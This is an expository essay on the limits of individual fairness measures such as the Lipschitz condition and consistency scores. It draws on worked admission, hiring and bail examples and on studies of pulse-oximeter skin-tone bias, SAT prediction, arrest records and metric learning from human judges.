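In the test example, let d be the difference between two people divided by 30, so that the lowest and highest scores are 1 apart. If d uses true skill, the groups already match, with 20 people at each level. The earthmover distance is then zero, and any rule that satisfies the condition must admit both groups at the same rate. If d uses test scores, each B has to move up 10 points to match the other group, a distance of 10/30. No other way of matching the groups has a smaller average distance, because their average scores differ by 10 points. Feature bias therefore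 raises the permitted gap in admission rates from zero to one third.

The graded rule produces the largest gap the condition allows, admitting on average two thirds of the As and one third of the Bs. The cutoff produces a larger gap, 60% against 20%, because it violates the condition. Applicants who score 55 and 60 are only 1/6 apart, but the cutoff always rejects the first and always admits the second.

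The theorem sets only a maximum for the gap, so biased features allow a gap but don't make it inevitable. But a college that wants the highest scorers has a reason to use as steep a rule as the condition permits. Dwork and colleagues anticipated that distances between members of different groups might be less reliable than distances within a group, as is the case with the entrance test. For such cases, they suggest enforcing the Lipschitz condition only within each group and requiring demographic parity between groups.

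### Random noise and group-linked error

Measurement errors can also be unrelated to group. Suppose the entrance test scores half the people at each skill level in both groups 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low. With the cutoff at 60, the college admits 60 people from each group, which is the right number, but in each group it admits 20 unqualified applicants and rejects 20 qualified ones.

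| Error in the test | As admitted | Bs admitted | Wrong decisions | Consistency on scores | Consistency on true skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 points low for Bs | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 points high or low at random | 60 | 60 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Random noise causes twice as many wrong decisions as the group-linked error and leads to equally skilled people being treated less alike, but it does not put either group at a disadvantage. The two groups still have the same distribution of scores, so the earthmover distance between them stays at zero. Consistency calculated from the scores is 1.00 in all three cases, so it detects neither the random noise nor the group-linked error.

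Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that noise may make all decisions less fair, but they believe that the "what you see is what you get" view and standard methods for learning from noisy data can handle it. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of distortion, which depends on the most distorted pair. Two equally skilled applicants can score 20 points apart on a noisy test, so the "what you see is what you get" assumption formally fails. In practice, noise differs from bias because repeated testing can reduce independent random errors. But if a test reads 10 points low for the Bs, their average score will still be 10 points too low however many times they take it.

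### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip. Doctors can also measure blood oxygen directly in a sample of arterial blood, so researchers can compare the observed value (the oximeter's reading) with something very close to the construct (the patient's actual blood oxygen).

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to covid patients for home use. They collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements from 903 critically ill adults, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light. At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model.

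This small difference had a large effect near a cutoff. The health service told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin. A rule that gives the same advice for the same reading would therefore have perfect consistency on the readings but miss a larger share of darker-skinned patients who need help than of lighter-skinned ones.

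The manufacturing standard for oximeters combines systematic and random error in one number. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern by skin tone in that number because random error dominated it. A device can therefore meet a general accuracy standard and still have an error that differs by group and matters at the cutoff.

The error also varies with the reading, rather than being a constant shift. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters overestimated oxygen levels by an average of 2.60 percentage points for Black patients, compared with 1.71 for all patients, and that racial differences grew as the readings fell. An experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, points to a physical cause. Pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen,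 which distorts the device's calculation.

Researchers disagree about how much pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Martin and colleagues cite two large earlier studies. One, of 394 intensive-care patients, found larger overestimates for darker skin, and the other, of 400 hospital patients, found no effect of skin tone. Both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone. A meta-analysis, *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, found an average overestimate of 1.27 percentage points for dark skin and 0.70 for light skin, but no significant difference between light and medium skin. Martin and colleagues also caution that poor circulation in critically ill patients may have made the error larger than it would be at home. At high oxygen levels, all five of their oximeter models read too low, so the higher readings for dark skin were sometimes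 more accurate.

The effect on treatment is even less certain. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025) used causal methods to estimate the effect of racial discrepancies in oximeter readings on the use of invasive ventilation, and found it was minimal. Intensive-care doctors have other information about their patients, so a faulty reading may matter less to them than to someone deciding at home whether to call for help.

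### Test scores and arrest records

The evidence is weaker for features meant to capture something nobody can measure directly. Friedler and colleagues' example of structural bias is the SAT, a US college admissions test. They cite *Unfair Treatment?*, in which Santelices and Wilson found that questions in the verbal section functioned differently for African American and white students.

Dorans (2010), a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT, disputes that finding in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*. The researchers who reported it had replicated the method of earlier research that Dorans had criticised, and Dorans argues that they failed to answer those criticisms. They also claimed to have studied four editions of the test but used only two. The correlation between a question's difficulty and its difference between the groups was −0.41 in one sample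 and −0.14 in another, although both samples answered the same questions.

Dorans also argues that an analysis of individual questions cannot show whether colleges use the total score fairly. To test that, researchers check whether scores predict college grades equally well for each group. They have repeatedly found that African American students earn lower college grades than their SAT scores predict. If grades measure the construct fairly, this error is the opposite of the one in the entrance test example, and treating equal scores equally would favour African American applicants.

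Later studies qualify these findings but do not reverse them. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, found that test scores do not underpredict the college performance of students from less advantaged backgrounds. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, followed graduates of New York City public high schools who attended the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, they found no racial difference in prediction among students from the same school. Overprediction was instead associated with the proportion of Black and Hispanic students at a school.

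These results give little support to the claim that the SAT understates how well disadvantaged students will do in college. They cannot show whether it understates their potential, because unequal schooling may affect college grades as well as test scores.

The direction of the error in arrest records can depend on the offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied violent crimes reported to the police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Lower arrest rates in places with larger shares of Black offenders largely explained the difference. For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face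 a higher risk of arrest.

They are mainly concerned with arrests as a label, but the same records become features when a risk assessment tool counts a defendant's past arrests. Two defendants with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes, and which of them committed more may depend on the type of crime and where they live.

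## What yes-or-no decisions do to individual fairness measures

The pulse oximeters' small error for dark skin was enough to change the advice for many patients near a cutoff. A yes-or-no classifier can likewise make opposite decisions about two people who barely differ. This is a problem for individual fairness measures even when the data are accurate. Biased data make it worse by putting equally deserving people from different groups on opposite sides of the cutoff.

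### Chains of similar people

Suppose 31 college applicants score 40, 41, 42 and so on up to 70 on a perfectly accurate test. The distance between two applicants is again the difference between their scores divided by 30, so each applicant is 1/30 away from the next. If the college rejects the applicant with 40 and admits the one with 70, its decision must change between two applicants with adjacent scores. Those two are 1/30 apart, but their treatment differs by 1, which is thirty times what the Lipschitz condition allows. A more precise test would not help, because with an applicant at every tenth of a point, the difference in treatment would be 300 times what the condition allows.

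Under the original condition, a yes-or-no rule passes only if everyone it accepts is at the maximum distance of 1 from everyone it rejects.

Friedler and colleagues state a theorem about any rule that chooses from a fixed list of decisions, such as yes and no, and uses each at least once. They argue that such a rule must treat some pair of similar people differently even if the features are accurate, and conclude that a discrete decision space "precludes fairness".

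The theorem needs an assumption that the paper does not state. The proof widens a ball around one person until it contains people with different decisions. The paper then claims that some much smaller ball near the edge must also contain both decisions, because the rule is injective. An injective rule never gives two people the same decision, which is impossible for a yes-or-no rule with more than two people. The smaller ball exists if the population contains a chain of similar people, but not every population does.

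For example, suppose half the applicants score between 40 and 45 and the other half between 65 and 70. A college that admits the upper half makes the same decision for any two people less than 20 points apart, so it is fair by Friedler and colleagues' definition under any reasonable standard of closeness. The college fails the strict Lipschitz condition because 20 points is a distance of only 2/3, but it passes the looser version with a constant of 1.5.

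Real populations seldom divide into clearly separate groups. Zhao and Ng trained a neural network on census data to predict who has a high income, and compared each person's predicted class with those of their five nearest neighbours. Before they added any fairness penalty, the classes differed in about 11% of these comparisons. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the figure was 12%.

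A metric can also be defined so that no chain connects any two different people. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) considers a metric that puts any two different people at a distance of 1 and uses features detailed enough to tell everyone apart, such as fingerprints or complete DNA sequences. Every possible classifier then satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

### Randomised decisions

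Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the classifier decide partly by chance. The graded rule from the entrance test example admits each applicant with probability (score − 40)/30, so neighbours in the chain have chances of admission that differ by exactly 1/30. This rule satisfies the condition but is less accurate than a cutoff. Among the 100 As, whose scores are accurate, a cutoff of 60 makes no mistakes, while the graded rule on average admits about 17 unqualified As and rejects 10 qualified ones. No rule that satisfies the condition can make fewer than about 27 mistakes on average.

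How the college draws the lots also matters, although the condition does not restrict it. If the college draws separately for each applicant, two people who score 55 each have a one-half chance of admission, and half the time only one of them gets in. The college could instead pick a single cutoff at random between 40 and 70 and apply it to everyone. Each person's chance of admission would be the same as before, but two applicants with the same score would always get the same decision. Neighbours in the chain would get different decisions only if the cutoff fell between them, which has a probability of 1/30.

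### From fair scores to unfair decisions

Most organisations calculate a score and apply a fixed threshold rather than draw lots. Räz points out that the resulting decisions need not be individually fair even if the scores are. A loan applicant just above the threshold and another just below it may have scores that easily satisfy the condition, but their decisions differ by 1.

In the entrance test example, the data are biased too. Suppose the college treats the graded rule's probabilities as scores and admits everyone with at least 0.5. Since the test reads 10 points low for the Bs, it would admit As with a skill of 55 or more but Bs only with a skill of 65 or more.

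| True skill | Gap between an A's and a B's chances: graded rule | Gap after a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 65 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.33 | 0 |

Without the threshold, the faulty test lowers every B's chance of admission by 33 percentage points. With the threshold, it causes Bs at two skill levels to be rejected when they would otherwise be admitted, and doesn't affect the other Bs. The gap between the groups' admission rates also grows from 33 to 40 percentage points, which is more than the Lipschitz condition would permit.

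If the test had been accurate for both groups, the threshold would still have separated applicants with similar scores of 50 and 55, but it would have fallen at the same skill level in both groups and admitted 80 people from each. The yes-or-no decision creates the sharp boundary, and the bias determines whom it harms. An auditor who checks only the scores would miss both effects.

### Universal rejection and raised risk scores

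Fleisher describes a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everybody the same, yet applicants who could have succeeded at college can rightly complain that this is unfair. The system satisfies the Lipschitz condition, passes a flip test and has a consistency score of 1.0.

Räz replies that universal rejection need not be discrimination, since no group does worse than another, and that it would be a very bad policy for anyone who needs accurate predictions. Dwork and colleagues rely on their loss function to rule it out for a similar reason. This defence is weaker if the loss is calculated from biased labels. In the hiring example, rejecting all 200 applicants would be wrong for the 100 who are qualified, but it would contradict only 70 of the recorded labels.

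Fleisher's other case is a system that raises everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk score is above 0.5, and a developer adds 0.1 to every score. The differences between defendants stay the same, so the scores still satisfy the condition, but the court now also detains everyone who originally scored between 0.4 and 0.5. If 30 of the 100 defendants in group B and 10 of the 100 in group A were in that range, the change harms three times as many people in group B as in group A.

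As Räz notes, the court would probably move its threshold to offset the change, so someone who wanted to harm a group this way would need to control both the scores and the threshold. The same shift could happen by accident. If the training labels overstate reoffending equally for everyone, all the scores will tend to be too high, and comparing defendants will not reveal the error.

### What a lottery scores

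The consistency score can be high even when decisions have nothing to do with merit. Suppose an employer ignores the applications and gives each person a job independently with probability p. Two applicants get different decisions if the first gets a yes and the second a no, or the other way round. The probability of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The expected gap between a person and their neighbours is also 2p(1 − p), however many neighbours the score uses. In *iFair* (2018), Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum take the absolute difference between a person and each of ten neighbours, then average these differences, in a formula that they say fixes a minor bug in the original. AIF360 instead takes the absolute difference between the person and the neighbours' average. The two versions agree for yes-or-no decisions, because someone with a 1 can't be below any neighbour and someone with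 a 0 can't be above any, so no differences cancel. The lottery's expected consistency is therefore 1 − 2p(1 − p).

| Share of people who get a yes | Expected consistency of a lottery |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 |
| 5% | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.820 |
| 20% | 0.680 |
| 50% | 0.500 |

A consistency score therefore means little without the rate of positive decisions. The census classifier that Zhao and Ng trained had a score of 0.893 before they added a fairness penalty. Giving positive decisions to about 6% of people at random would produce about the same score.

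Individual fairness was supposed to expose abuses such as random selection within a minority. Suppose a firm hires 100 As strictly on merit and hires 5% of 100 Bs by lottery. If the metric contains a proxy for group, so that everyone's neighbours come from their own group, consistency is 1.0 for the As and about 0.905 for the Bs, or 0.95 overall. If the firm hired 40% of the Bs by lottery, the overall score would fall to 0.76, so the firm scores better here by hiring fewer Bs.

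The Lipschitz condition has a different limitation here. All the Bs have the same chance, so no pair of Bs can violate it. The condition fails only if the metric puts qualified As, whose chance is 1, close to qualified Bs, whose chance is 0.05.

### Gerrymandering

Constant scores and uniform shifts are crude, but Räz shows that someone can also alter part of a score's range to harm a particular group without violating the Lipschitz condition. Räz calls this gerrymandering individual fairness. The method starts with a score that satisfies the condition and applies a function that never increases the difference between two people's scores, so the new score must satisfy it too.

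One such function, a local contraction, flattens part of the range. For example, it could give 0.4 to everyone who scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and subtract 0.1 from every score above 0.5 so that no gap opens up. If 50% of Bs and 20% of As are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20% of each group score above 0.5, the Bs' average score falls by 0.045 and the As' by 0.03.

A threshold can enlarge the small difference of 0.015. If a lender approves scores of 0.45 or more, the contraction takes approval away from half the people in the flattened range, or 25 in every 100 Bs and 10 in every 100 As. Applicants who scored between 0.5 and 0.55 also lose approval.

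A folding map instead reverses the order within the chosen range. Applied between 0.4 and 0.5, it turns a score of 0.42 into 0.38 and a score of 0.48 into 0.32, so the better applicant ranks lower. Everyone above 0.5 loses 0.2. Average losses in the same population are exactly twice those under the contraction. Räz compares the result to the scheme that Dwork and colleagues warned about, in which a firm deliberately picks a group's weaker candidates. The Lipschitz condition does not prevent that scheme after all, because it limits how far apart people's scores are but not their order.

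These manipulations work on accurate data, provided the groups' scores have different distributions. If the distributions are the same, any manipulation that harms one group harms the other equally. Biased features can create such differences between equal groups, as the entrance test did. Dwork and colleagues' theorem still limits the gap in average scores that any manipulation can produce, but biased features raise that limit by moving the groups' distributions further apart.

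Räz notes that a developer can introduce a contraction without bad intentions, by normalising scores or sorting people into risk categories of equal size. Räz recommends requiring scores to preserve people's order where order matters, and adding a group measure such as demographic parity, which would detect the gaps.

In a 2022 draft of the paper, Räz went further and proposed "Leibniz fairness", which the published version leaves out. Leibniz fairness specifies the right probability of each outcome for each person. This leaves no room for gerrymandering, but it assumes that somebody already knows what would be fair to everyone, and it gives no guidance about new applicants.

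### Scores for each person

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu try to improve the consistency score itself in *Beyond Consistency* (2025). Besides their warning about averaging, they object, according to Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, that the score is sensitive to the metric. Waller and colleagues look at each person's own consistency, which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of neighbours who got the same decision. Zhao and Ng describe two scores built from it. The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose own consistency reaches a chosen level, such as 0.5. Balanced Conditioned Consistency adds up the consistency of the people who reach that level and divides by the total number of people.

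In the hiring example, if similarity includes neighbourhood, the recruiters' decisions have a Proportional Consistency Score of 0.90 at a level of 0.5 and a Balanced Conditioned Consistency of 0.84. The classifier that hires no Bs gets 1.0 on both, so it still looks better than the recruiters.

The individual results are misleading. Only the 20 qualified Bs whom the recruiters hired fall below 0.5, because most of their neighbours were rejected. The 30 whom the recruiters wrongly rejected have a consistency of 0.6 and pass. When most of a person's neighbours received biased decisions, the measure flags that person for having been treated correctly. If similarity depends on qualification alone, most of the qualified Bs' neighbours are people the recruiters hired, and the measure correctly singles out the 30 wrongly rejected Bs.

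Zhao and Ng's version works with predicted probabilities and gives closer neighbours more weight. Each person's residual is

rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where f(xᵢ) is the person's predicted probability and the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over the neighbourhood. A large residual, positive or negative, means that the prediction is unusual for people like them. It singles out the same 20 hired Bs when similarity includes neighbourhood, because it too measures distance from the local norm.

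The residual is also uninformative for someone with no neighbours, because it compares that person only with themselves and is always zero. Zhao and Ng report these cases separately. Such cases made up 1.5% of the census test data but 25% of the test cases in one analysis of a small medical dataset. If sampling bias leaves few members of a group in the data, those members may be more likely to get these meaningless perfect results.

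### The direction of unfairness

Consistency scores and absolute residuals also do not show who benefits from a difference. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that a measure of individual fairness should have a direction, for example by ranking the possible decisions from worse to better. They also argue that fairness should rest on comparisons between people and that any failure should come with finite evidence. Their approach then measures how the harm is distributed between subgroups while keeping the evidence about individuals, which could help people challenge a decision.

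Adding a direction, so that a rejection counts as worse than an offer, corrects the mistake about the recruiters. With neighbourhood in the metric, each of the 600 conflicting pairs consists of a hired B and a rejected B, so the pairs are now evidence that the 30 rejected Bs are the people harmed.

Recording which applicant in a pair did worse also adds information when the metric is good. If the metric compares applicants only by qualification, the classifier that hires no Bs gives each of the 100 qualified applicants the same gap of 0.5, including both the As it hires and the Bs it rejects. A directed comparison shows 2,500 pairs in which a qualified B did worse than a qualified A, and none in which a qualified A did worse than a qualified B.

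It cannot make up for a biased metric, however. If neighbourhood counts towards similarity, this classifier never gives two similar people different decisions, so there is no evidence that anyone was harmed. Rejecting everyone also goes undetected, because a measure that relies on comparisons can only detect harm when somebody else was treated better.

### Training for local agreement

Zhao and Ng also use their residual during training, by penalizing its average squared value. They tested the method on seven datasets. Two involved predicting yes-or-no outcomes (the census and reoffending data), two salaries and medical charges, and three the time until an event such as death or rearrest.

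The comparison of methods on the census data used balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) and the share of people with a residual above 0.005.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | People with a residual above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 0.767 | 50% |
| iFlipper (the setting with the most local agreement) | 0.748 | 55% |
| Zhao and Ng's penalty | 0.737 | 18% |
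| Penalty on differences between pairs | 0.735 | 18% |
| SenSeI | 0.710 | 19% |

SenSR and SenSeI train models to be less sensitive to changes linked to protected attributes. Zhao and Ng's penalty lost less accuracy than SenSeI at a similar level of local agreement, but it hardly improved on the simpler penalty on pairs. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels.

As Zhao and Ng strengthened the penalty on the census data, the mean consistency of the decisions rose from 0.893 to 0.947 with almost no loss in the model's ability to rank people. On the reoffending data, consistency rose from 0.880 to 0.990, but the probability that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 0.674 to 0.618 (guessing would achieve 0.5). The average difference between similar people's predictions fell by 68%, which suggests that the model was moving towards giving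 everyone much the same score and, eventually, rejecting everyone.

The measures also rank individuals differently. Zhao and Ng ranked people by their residual measure and by Waller and colleagues' consistency measure, and found correlations mostly between 0.15 and 0.35 on the census data. On the reoffending data, many correlations were close to zero, so the two measures would give largely unrelated answers about which defendants had been treated inconsistently.

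Zhao and Ng caution that their score does not certify fair treatment and that a model with strong local agreement may still produce systematic disparities between groups. The step in their method that can counteract biased data comes before the penalty. They calculate each group's average features and remove the directions in which these averages differ, both from the features the model uses and from the similarity comparisons. In the hiring example, half of each group is qualified, so the averages differ only in neighbourhood. Removing neighbourhood leaves qualification, and a classifier trained on qualification hires everyone qualified, with or without the penalty.

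The same step can remove information that the decision needs. In the entrance test example, the only feature is the score, and the groups' average scores differ by 10 points. Removing that difference removes the score itself, so the college cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones in either group.

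## Whether a better similarity metric solves the problem

The college with the faulty entrance test could correct the scores instead of discarding them, and defenders of individual fairness can argue that the measure always required this. The "awareness" in *Fairness Through Awareness* refers to a metric that somebody chooses for the task. Dwork and colleagues accept that this metric may take group membership into account, for example to increase ethnic or geographic diversity. On this view, most of the failures described so far come from using raw distances between records, which Dwork and colleagues never recommended.

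### Correcting the entrance test

Fleisher imagines a university that adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation. A suitable metric for this university would treat a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

The same approach works for the entrance test that reads 10 points low for the Bs. The college adds 10 points to every B's score before it calculates distances, so an A with 60 and a B with 50 are at distance zero. Under this metric, the graded rule violates the Lipschitz condition, and the consistency score of the original cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.80. If the college applies the cutoff of 60 to the corrected scores, it admits 60 people from each group and makes no mistakes, and its decisions have a consistency score of 1.0.

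The classifier also needs each applicant's group as an input. Suppose the college uses the corrected metric but gives the classifier only the uncorrected scores. An A with 50 and a B with 40 are equally skilled, so the Lipschitz condition requires the classifier to give scores of 40 and 50 the same chance of admission. The same holds for 50 and 60, and for 60 and 70, so all four scores must carry the same chance. The scores 45, 55 and 65 must likewise share one chance, which can differ from the first by at most 1/6. A classifier this restricted can barely distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. The situation is realistic. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) notes that the designers of a metric may have access to sensitive attributes that the learning algorithm lacks for legal, social or practical reasons.

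Correcting the scores also makes the college fail a flip test. Relabelling someone in group A with a score of 50 or 55 as a B lifts them over the cutoff, and relabelling someone in group B with one of those scores as an A drops them below it. The decision changes for 40 people in each group, so the flip test result is 0.40, while the uncorrected cutoff gets a perfect 0. Fleisher makes a similar criticism of methods that require the same result whenever only the protected attribute changes, because they cannot count affirmative action as fair. The awareness reply can therefore be used to defend the Lipschitz condition and the consistency score, but not the flip test.

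### Asking people who is similar

In the example, everyone knows that the test reads 10 points low. In practice, somebody has to find out how far apart each pair of applicants really is, and 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs. Dwork and colleagues thought that machine learning could supply many of the distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. They also asked how few distances an expert panel would need to provide to approximate the metric.

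*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes learning the metric by questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter does not have to describe the metric. Once one person, r, is chosen as a reference point, the arbiter answers questions such as "is x or y closer to r?" until everyone is in order of distance from r, which takes roughly 1,500 comparisons for 200 people. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the order. If the two distances differ by more than a tolerance α, the method splits the range in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise it assigns everyone in the range the same distance. The procedure needs few numerical questions, which people find harder than comparisons.

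The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their distances from r:

d_r(x, y) = | d(r, x) − d(r, y) |.

If person x is 0.2 from a reference person r and person y is 0.5 from r, then x and y are between 0.3 and 0.7 apart. The method uses the lower figure. Underestimates are safe because a smaller distance makes the Lipschitz condition stricter, but they can make it too strict to be useful. For example, two very different people who are both 0.5 from r get an estimated distance of zero. Ilvento therefore repeats the process with several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

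The resulting metric never exceeds the arbiter's distances by more than α. But if the arbiter treats the entrance test as an accurate measure of skill and places A and B 1/3 apart when they are equally skilled, the method may reproduce that distance. The main results also assume that the arbiter is consistent, doesn't change their mind, and agrees with any other arbiters. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numerical answers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

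Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow experts to make mistakes. Their experts only answer whether person i is more similar to j or to k. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that an expert picks j:

P(j) = exp(d²(i, k)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

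If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 2, the expert correctly picks j about 73% of the time, and makes fewer mistakes when the difference between the distances is larger. The method selects the Mahalanobis distance that makes the observed answers most likely. Mahalanobis distances can give different weights to features and combinations of features. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the numbers of people and computing steps grow.

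In their experiments, they trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric and then checked them under the true one. Across three real and two synthetic datasets, the fairness results differed by only 0.14% to 0.60%. But the "true" metric was a random matrix, and a computer simulated the experts' answers from it. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover the metric behind a set of answers, but they don't show that human answers reflect a fair metric. The experiments also used answers to half of all possible questions about 120 people. That is roughly 840,000 answers, which would take one person about 2,300 hours at ten seconds each.

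Kim and colleagues avoid learning the whole metric. They ask experts for the distances of a small random sample of pairs and relax the Lipschitz condition so that it applies to averages. For every set S in a large collection of sets of pairs, they require

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where f is the classifier's score and τ is a small tolerance. The sets can be much more specific than race or sex, for example pairs of people who match on a few chosen features. The number of distances the experts must supply grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the collection can be very large. This protects qualified members of a disadvantaged group, provided that some set in the collection picks them out together with similar members of the other group.

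The experts' answers may contain errors, but Kim and colleagues assume that the answers equal the true distance on average. They also caution that a metric that seems objective, such as a comparison of credit scores, may encode historical discrimination.

### Learning from examples of comparable people

Naming people who deserve similar treatment may be easier than judging the distances between people. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods that learn a metric from people's judgments of who is comparable. FACE uses groups of comparable people. It finds the directions in the data along which members of a group differ most and removes them from the metric, on the assumption that they reflect sensitive attributes. EXPLORE uses pairs that somebody has marked as comparable or not comparable, and fits a metric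 under which comparable pairs tend to be close.

FACE depends on how comparable the people in each group really are. The bound on its error includes the term

b = 1 / (R − 1),

where R is the ratio of the smallest variation along the sensitive directions to the largest variation from everything else. If R is 11, b is 0.1, but if R is 3, b is 0.5. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce this term. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE when there is less agreement about who is comparable.

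Both methods worked fairly well on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and can, for instance, associate African American names with unpleasant words. Mukherjee and colleagues treated popular baby names as comparable, on the reasonable view that a name shouldn't matter when an employer screens CVs. Each method made five of the seven racist, sexist or otherwise unfair associations tested statistically insignificant, and kept all three of the harmless ones tested, such as the association of flowers with pleasant words.

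Their experiment on the census data took its comparisons from a much weaker source, the recorded label. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and any two people in different income classes as not comparable. In the hiring example, the equivalent rule would mark each of the 30 wrongly rejected Bs as comparable to the 50 unqualified As and not comparable to the 50 qualified As. That makes 3,000 misleading pairs, and a metric trained on them would reproduce the recruiters' bias.

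| Method (census data) | Balanced accuracy | Gap in true positive rates between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.179 |
| SenSR with its original metric | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| SenSR with a metric from EXPLORE | 79.4% | 0.065 |

The learned metric improved slightly on the original one, but SenSR had already achieved most of the reduction in the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues also removed from the learned metric a direction that predicts gender, so the result did not come from the comparisons alone.

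Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, collect examples in a "fairness graph", which links people who are equally deserving. Experts can supply the links directly. If the groups are too different to compare, experts can instead rank people within each group, and the method links those at the same rank, such as the top tenth of each group. It then converts each person's features x into a new description z by minimising

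(1 − γ) Σ Wˣᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ Wᶠᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

The first sum keeps people with similar records together, and the second brings linked people together. The setting γ determines how much the links count. New applicants need no links, because the method converts their features in the same way.

Linking people by their rank within each group would correct the entrance test without anybody knowing that the error is 10 points. The weakest fifth of the As score 50 and the weakest fifth of the Bs score 40, but both have a true skill of 50. This works only because the two groups are equally skilled, which the method assumes. If the Bs were really 5 points less skilled on average, it would link an A with a skill of 60 to a B with a skill of 55.

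Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS reoffending data, in which 55% of African American defendants and 41% of the others were rearrested. They linked defendants from different groups who held the same rank within their own group, and acknowledge that this treats them as similar "irrespective of their true risk". The two groups had almost equal error rates and rates of positive predictions, which is unsurprising given how they chose the links. The method ranked defendants overall about as well as other methods did. The abstract describes the judgments for this dataset as human, but the rankings came from the risk scores of an undisclosed commercial algorithm.

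For a second dataset, on violent crime in US communities, Lahoti and colleagues did use human opinions. Residents had rated the safety of about 1,500 communities from one to five stars on a website, and the method linked communities with equal ratings. Decisions became more consistent between linked communities but less consistent between communities with similar records, and predictions became less accurate. Lahoti and colleagues note that residents tend to view their own neighbourhood's safety favourably, which could bias the links in favour of African American neighbourhoods.

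### Experiments with human judges

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant read descriptions of the same 200 defendants, rated how likely each defendant was to reoffend within two years, and decided whether to grant bail.

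The participants' bail decisions matched what happened 62.4% of the time. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%. People who agree about a defendant's risk may therefore still disagree about how to treat them.

Wang and colleagues then learned metrics that put defendants with similar ratings close together. On comparisons among defendants held back from training, the learned metrics matched the participants' ratings clearly better than straight-line distance did. When they used the COMPAS tool's scores instead of human ratings, straight-line distance got 31% to 40% of comparisons wrong, and the better of two learned metrics got 29% to 38% wrong. The improvements of 2 to 5 percentage points are about as large as the reported uncertainties, although Wang and colleagues describe the margin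 as large.

The ratings also measure participants' estimates of the chance of another crime rather than fairness. Wang and colleagues paid participants a bonus of 10 cents for each bail decision that agreed with the recorded outcome and deducted 10 cents for each that did not. This gave participants a reason to reproduce the label, including any bias in it.

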